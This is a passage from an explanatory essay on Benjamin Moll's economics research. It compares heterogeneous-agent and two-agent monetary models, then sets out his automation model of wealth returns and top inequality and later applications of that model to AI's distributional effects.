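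They also studied whose wages rise in an expansion. If the extra pay goes mainly to people with a high MPC, total spending should rise by more. In survey data, people with low incomes gain and lose most as the economy moves, and this raised the response by between 2 and 23 per cent, depending on the estimation method. In Social Security records, the pay of the highest earners also moves a lot with the economy, and the response was 7 per cent lower than if everyone's pay moved equally. So the direction of the effect depends on the data source. These estimates also cover all ups and downs of the economy, including those unrelated to monetary policy.

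A more realistic treatment of investment left the total effect of a rate cut almost unchanged but changed who benefits. When firms find it costly to expand quickly, a cut raises share prices more and wages less, so more of the gain goes to wealthy households. Alves and colleagues also note that all government debt in the model is very short-term, so a cut immediately lowers the government's interest costs. Real governments have many long-term bonds at fixed rates, which would make this budget effect smaller.

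### Are two types of household enough?

The main objection to HANK is that much simpler models can produce many of the same results. Debortoli and Galí (2017), in *Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, traced the differences between HANK and RANK to two sources. One is the gap in average consumption between households that have reached a borrowing limit and those that have not, and the other is inequality among those that have not. A two-agent model includes only the first source.

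Debortoli and Galí (2025), in *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They built three HANK models of increasing complexity and looked for a simple counterpart to each. RANK is a good approximation when no household reaches its borrowing limit. When some do, the usual TANK model leaves out important effects, such as the lower interest payments of people in debt. Debortoli and Galí gave the hand-to-mouth households in TANK some debt, some shares and lower wages, and this version came close to HANK. Another version, with both poor and wealthy hand-to-mouth households, matched a two-asset model like that of Kaplan and colleagues reasonably well.

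The models become even more alike when the central bank responds to inflation. Debortoli and Galí assume that inequality does not affect the level of output at which inflation is stable. So if the central bank keeps inflation perfectly stable, output is the same in every model, however unequal the households are.

Kaplan and colleagues had already answered an earlier form of the objection. They pointed out that savers in TANK never worry about running out of money, so they react to interest rates much more than savers in HANK, and the direct effect is about 2.5 times as large. This reply is strong against the usual TANK model but weaker against the 2025 versions, which Debortoli and Galí designed to reproduce HANK's predictions for the whole economy. Finding the right simple model is also easier once someone has solved the complicated one. Galí answered that economists who want to match data,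 not HANK, can start with the simple model.

He gave it at a conference whose discussion appears in NBER's *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations*. Several participants named questions for which two types may be too few. Adrien Auclert said that inequality matters most when governments borrow to spend. Ricardo Reis added that payments from one group to another have very different effects in the two kinds of model, and that economists could test this difference. Galí agreed that HANK suits some questions better. His co-author Davide Debortoli noted that saving for fear of bad times, which TANK leaves out, seems to explain little of ordinary business cycles but may have mattered more in the Great Recession and the pandemic.

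So a good two-agent model may be enough to predict how total output responds to an ordinary change in interest rates. But it cannot show how people move in and out of hardship, and it is much less useful for working out who gains from a policy.

### Few rules for central banks

Moll (2020), in *Research Agenda*, draws some broad lessons from the work on HANK, chiefly that changes in income matter more than economists had thought and the timing of spending matters less, but he finds few precise results that hold in general. "The devil is in the detail, so nuance is required," he writes, and he thinks this is a good thing because the world is complicated. But when small changes in assumptions can make policy look stronger or weaker, as Debortoli also complained at the conference, it is hard for evidence to count against this kind of model as a whole.

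The findings imply that central banks' power depends partly on things they do not control, such as hiring, investment and the government's budget. De Guindos made the same point in his 2018 speech. He also used the model to answer the complaint that low interest rates hurt savers, by pointing out that many savers also have jobs and wages that depend on how the economy is doing.

Central banks invited Moll, Kaplan and Violante so often that in August 2019 Moll and Kaplan started a four-day course in Chicago for economists from central banks and finance ministries. About 20 people came to the first one, and they cancelled the second because of the pandemic. In 2020 Moll thought that HANK models had already played some part in the Federal Reserve's new policy framework, but that economists needed more experience with them before using them day to day. He wanted them to become one option among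 several and did not expect them to replace all other models. Tomás Martinez, of the Brazilian university Insper, has since taught the paper at a workshop, apparently for Brazil's central bank, using slides titled *Monetary Policy According to HANK*.

Policymakers can also use the ideas without solving the full model. Moll's favourite example is a calculation for the euro area by Jiri Slacalek, Oreste Tristani and Violante, who combined survey data on what households own, owe and earn with estimates of the MPC. The wealthy hand-to-mouth, about 12 per cent of households, gain from a rate cut because, among the holdings it affects directly, their debts exceed their assets by an average of €17,000. With all the effects added up, a cut of one percentage point raises total consumption by about 0.7 per cent.

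Moll believes this reasoning is easier to explain to policymakers than RANK, because they know from experience that people differ. Debortoli and Galí recommend two-agent models for the same purpose, since an economist can solve them with pen and paper.

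## How did he come to study automation, and what did he find?

Moll came to automation from an earlier question about why top incomes had risen so quickly. Economists have known since Vilfredo Pareto's work in the 1890s that high incomes follow a regular pattern, in which the super-rich are ahead of the rich by about the same proportion as the rich are ahead of the well-off. In the United States these gaps have widened since about 1980. In *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016), Moll, Xavier Gabaix, Lasry and Lions examined whether the usual theories could explain how fast they had widened.

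Those theories rely on random growth, in which everyone's income or wealth rises or falls by a random percentage each year and a few people who are lucky many times in a row become extremely rich. If something then makes fortunes grow faster, top inequality rises only slowly, because large fortunes take decades to build. The four economists found this too slow to match the American data and proposed two changes that would speed it up. Growth could depend on how much a person already has, or some people could get rich much faster than others for long periods. Theories of "superstars", in which the best performers in a field earn a large part of its income, can work this way.

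In his October 2017 research statement, Moll described the 2016 paper as a study of "the causes" of rising inequality at the top. Three years later, in his research agenda, he wrote more cautiously that it did not assess the causes people debate in public, such as technical change, globalization and rent-seeking. The later description fits better, since the paper narrowed down what a good explanation would look like without testing any particular one.

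The 2017 statement does not mention automation. By 2019, the year he joined the LSE, Moll had a first version of a paper on it with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, who had already built models of automation with the economist Daron Acemoglu. In the 2020 agenda, Moll explained that he thought the paper was needed because economists had written a lot about how technology affects wages, but people also receive income from capital, especially those at the top, where incomes have risen most.

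### Who gains when machines replace workers?

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) presents a model in which firms produce by carrying out tasks, such as welding or bookkeeping. Automation lets machines or software do some tasks that only workers could do before. The capital share, α, is the part of total income that goes to the owners of capital, and it equals the share of tasks, by value, that capital performs. Automation therefore raises both α and firms' demand for capital.

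What happens next depends on how people save. In the textbook model, one average household saves more whenever the return to wealth is above its discount rate, ρ. It keeps saving until the additional machines push the return back down to ρ. Owners of capital therefore gain only for a while, and in the long run workers as a group receive the whole benefit, though some can still lose.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo change this by letting households lose their fortunes. Each year a household has a probability p of losing everything it owns, after which it starts again with only its wage. Savers now have to keep replacing the lost wealth, and they save enough only if the return stays above ρ. In the long run it settles at

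r = ρ + p · σ · α_net.

Here r is the yearly return to wealth, and α_net is the capital share after depreciation. The symbol σ measures how reluctant people are to shift consumption over time, so it is the inverse of the σ in the earlier sections.

The formula follows from comparing what households save with what they lose. Let K be all the capital in the economy and W a year's wages. Future wages are also a kind of wealth, worth W/r today, and Moll and his co-authors call the sum of the two effective wealth. A household's effective wealth grows at the rate (r − ρ)/σ as long as it avoids a loss, while losses remove pK a year from the economy. Total capital stays constant when

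(r − ρ)/σ · (K + W/r) = pK.

Solving for r gives the formula, because rK/(rK + W) is the net capital share.

Suppose that ρ is 4 per cent, p is 4.5 per cent, σ is 2 and machines never wear out, so α and α_net are equal. With a capital share of 0.30, the return is 4 + 9 × 0.30 = 6.7 per cent. If automation raises the share to 0.40, the return rises to 7.6 per cent and stays there. The capital stock grows by 18 per cent, from about 4.5 to 5.3 times yearly output, but would have grown by a third if the return were fixed.

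This difference helps answer the common objection that if automation had reduced the share of wages in American income, investment should have boomed. In Moll and colleagues' simulation of the United States, the ratio of capital to output rises by only 15 per cent, which they say is well within the range of the data. With a fixed return, it would rise by 25 per cent.

The higher return also explains how average wages can fall even though the economy has become more productive. Any gain in productivity must go either to workers or to owners of capital:

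productivity gain = (1 − α) · rise in average wages + α · rise in the cost of capital

In the example, machines save 30 per cent of the cost of the tasks they take over. Those tasks make up a tenth of output, so productivity rises by about 3 per cent. But the cost of capital also rises by about 13 per cent, and capital accounts for roughly 35 per cent of all costs, so owners receive extra income worth about 4.5 per cent of output. Because this exceeds the whole productivity gain, average wages have to fall by about 2 per cent. If the return on capital had stayed fixed, wages would have risen by nearly 5 per cent.

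Moll and colleagues prove that, for a given amount of automation, the average wage falls if p is above some threshold and rises if it is below. Moll writes in the 2020 agenda that when robots outperform workers, workers always benefit in the long run in the textbook models, whereas in his model "this benefits people owning lots of robots".

### How fortunes grow

The same formula determines how unequal wealth becomes at the top. In the example, about one family in 90 goes a century without losing its fortune. Over that century, such a family's effective wealth grows to 3.9 times its starting level at the old return (1.35 per cent a year) and to six times at the new return (1.8 per cent a year).

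Economists measure this kind of inequality with a tail index, which is higher when the very rich are further ahead of the rich. In the model, the index equals the growth rate of surviving fortunes divided by p, the rate at which fortunes disappear. It rises from 1.35/4.5 = 0.30 before automation to 1.8/4.5 = 0.40 after, matching the capital share in each case. The index doesn't depend on p because more frequent losses would also raise the return, by just enough to make surviving fortunes grow faster in the same proportion.

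Among people with the same wage, the top 1 per cent hold a share of effective wealth equal to 0.01 raised to the power (1 − α_net). In the example, automation raises their share from about 4.0 to 6.3 per cent. Actual wealth is much more concentrated, partly because effective wealth includes everyone's future wages.

James Meade in 1964 and Thomas Piketty in 2014 had described a simpler link between the capital share and inequality. Rich people own more capital, so they gain when more of national income goes to capital, even if the distribution of ownership stays the same. Moll and colleagues calculate that this effect is small. In 1980 the top 1 per cent of Americans received 15.3 per cent of capital income and 8.3 per cent of labour income. If the net capital share rose by ten percentage points, their share of total income would rise by only 0.7 points. Their share of total income actually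 rose from 10 to 20 per cent between 1980 and 2012. In Moll's model, automation has a larger effect because it also concentrates the ownership of capital.

The sudden loss of everything is unrealistic for most families. Moll and colleagues treat it as a simple stand-in for real events, such as a business failing, a person dying without leaving an inheritance, or an heir spending the fortune. They argue that partial losses would be enough to keep the return above ρ, and that faster growth of fortunes produces more inequality in many other models. These arguments defend the direction of the effect well, but the exact equality between the tail index and the capital share is a feature of the simple model and disappears once investments are risky.

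### Falling interest rates and rising returns

The most obvious evidence against the theory is that interest rates fell. Moll and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted return on safe US assets dropped by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020. In 2020 Moll declined to report the numbers from the first version of the paper because he and his co-authors were addressing this problem by adding several assets with different returns.

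In the extended model, only some households can invest in businesses, and the rest hold safe bonds. Businesses are risky, so they have to pay a higher return than bonds, and automation widens that gap by raising the return on business capital. An ageing population or slower growth can push safe rates down without making wealth more equal.

Lower safe rates can even make wealth less equal, because rich investors borrow. Moll and colleagues estimate that the wealthiest add about 30 cents of borrowed money to every dollar of their own, counting the debts of their businesses. If the return on businesses rises by 1 percentage point and the safe rate falls by 2, these investors gain 1.3 points on their larger holding and save 0.6 points on their debt, so the return on their own money rises by 1.9 points.

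Three measures of the return on American business capital rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020. Moll and colleagues combined one of these measures with data on the assets and debts of the rich, and found that the return to investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. In a growing economy, though, inequality depends on how much faster successful investors get richer than everyone else. This gap, measured by r − ρ − σg, where g is the economy's growth rate, rose by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Part of that increase came from slower growth, which is unrelated to automation in the model.

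So the fall in safe rates does not refute the theory, but the rise in returns could have had a cause other than automation. Moll and colleagues say that higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would have the same effects on returns and top inequality as automation, if they raised the after-tax capital share by the same amount. Distinguishing between these causes would require other evidence, such as data on wages and investment.

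Risky investments also correct the simple model's tail index for American income, which is about 0.2 when the real figure is around 0.7. When returns are risky, a few investors have many good years in a row and become much richer than steady saving could make them. Moll and colleagues chose the amount of risk and the number of investors partly to match the tail index in 1980, so the match in that year is no evidence for the theory. But the amount of risk they needed is plausible, since returns in the model vary by 7.7 per cent a year, compared with about 6.4 per cent in an estimate based on Norwegian records.

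### Automating routine jobs

To find out how much automation could explain, Moll and colleagues simulated the American economy from 1980 to 2014. Over that period, the capital share of companies outside finance rose from 34.5 to 42.8 per cent. They assumed that automating routine jobs caused the whole increase, and divided it among wage levels according to how many workers at each level did routine work. They kept everything else as it was in 1980.

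In the new long-run equilibrium, real wages are 10 per cent lower for workers at the 25th percentile of the wage distribution and 7 per cent higher for those at the 95th. Households in the lower half of the income distribution lose 5 to 10 per cent of their total income, while the incomes of the top 0.1 per cent rise by 55 per cent. In the version with one average household, incomes at every level rise by 10 to 18 per cent.

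The tail index of income rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which means that the richest tenth of the top 1 per cent go from receiving about 35 per cent of that group's income to about 45 per cent. About four-fifths of the rise in the index comes from the higher return, and the rest comes from investors putting more of their money into risky businesses. In their introduction, Moll and colleagues say the rise is about 75 per cent of the increase that Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated from the data, but when they present the results, they say roughly 70 per cent.

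This percentage is how much automation would explain if it had caused the entire rise in the capital share. Moll and colleagues recognize that it probably did not, and mention rising profit margins as another cause. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, also cites Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share came from housing and profit margins. Housing matters less here because the simulation uses figures for companies, but the finding about profit margins applies directly. The 75 per cent is therefore better read as an upper estimate for automation within this model.

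The simulation also produces a realistic level of top inequality much too slowly, a fault that Moll and his co-authors had found in other theories in 2016. Moll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the same kind of solution as before, in which some people earn persistently higher returns than others. Records of individual wealth show that such differences exist, but the model does not yet include them, so it explains the size of the change in inequality better than its timing.

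Income data partly support the theory. In tax records, capital accounts for between 30 and 60 per cent of the income growth of the top 0.1 per cent. The share depends on how one counts the profits of some companies run by their owners, because those profits are partly a reward for the owners' work. Capital plays a larger role in broader estimates that cover all national income. At the bottom, incomes stagnated mainly because wages did, as in the model. But high wages contributed more to top incomes than they did in the model, so some other change must have raised the pay of top earners.

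The model also leaves out any effect of inequality on the economy as a whole, an effect that is central to HANK. Moll and colleagues accepted this to get formulas they could solve by hand, but it could matter a good deal for their main result. Ludwig Straub has proposed that people with high lifetime incomes save a larger share of that income. If so, automation that shifts income towards them also increases saving, which pushes the return back down. The model omits changing asset prices too, although Moll noted in the 2020 agenda that these account for a large part of the rise in wealth inequality.

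### From routine jobs to AI

*Uneven Growth* is about the automation of routine work and does not predict what advanced AI will do. Other economists have applied the paper to advanced AI, but a limited search found no remarks on the subject by Moll himself from 2025 or 2026.

The closest application is *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an IMF working paper that adapted the model to the United Kingdom and changed which workers the technology replaces. About 60 per cent of British workers at the 90th percentile of the income distribution are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th percentile. Routine automation, by contrast, mostly affected lower-paid workers. The table shows the predicted change in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100.

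| Technology | Wage inequality | Wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Routine automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |

AI makes wages more equal because it replaces well-paid work. Wealth still becomes less equal, because the return to capital rises no matter whose tasks the machines take over. The two wealth figures are so similar partly because Rockall and colleagues assume that AI affects as many working hours as routine automation did. If it affects more hours, wealth inequality should rise more. The fall in wage inequality is less certain, and it shrinks or disappears if AI also makes well-paid workers more productive.

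In Moll's model, firms automate every task they can. Rockall and colleagues also built a version in which firms decide how much AI to adopt. Because well-paid work is expensive, firms in this version adopt more AI than in the simpler one, and wealth inequality rises further. A 15 per cent tax on capital would then lower the Gini coefficient for wealth by 3.7 points, but it would also reduce output by 26.9 per cent and average wages by 11.8 per cent, partly because it discourages firms from using AI.

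The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026). He describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent overall and by about 30 per cent among the less skilled and experienced. Such tools may narrow the gaps between workers, but Leigh uses Moll's model to argue that total inequality could still rise because owners of capital would earn higher returns. He adds that businesses used to buy their own machines, whereas many now depend on a few AI providers. If those providers can charge high prices, the extended model implies still more inequality at the top, since higher profit margins work the same way as automation.

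Some recent work leaves out this mechanism. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, cite the paper but treat AI as something that workers produce, with no capital in the model. When AI companies compete, the engineers and researchers who build AI gain the most, and their wages grow faster than the economy. Workers whom AI can replace earn less. This approach usefully corrects models that don't explain how machines are produced, but it leaves out the chips and data centres that AI also needs. Jackson and Kanik note that investment in AI runs into the trillions of dollars, and the owners of that capital will expect a return.

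Wossnig's simulation keeps Moll's account of how fortunes grow, in which some people persistently earn higher returns than others, and adds foreign ownership. A country that imports its AI pays much of the income from it to owners abroad, who use their gains to buy more of the country's capital. In the main simulations, foreign owners end up with about 70 per cent of that capital. Wossnig takes no position on whether governments should tax AI. The simulation shows that a tax on residents' wealth would miss this income, but that governments could reach it by taxing AI revenue in the country where companies earn it, or licence fees as they leave the country.
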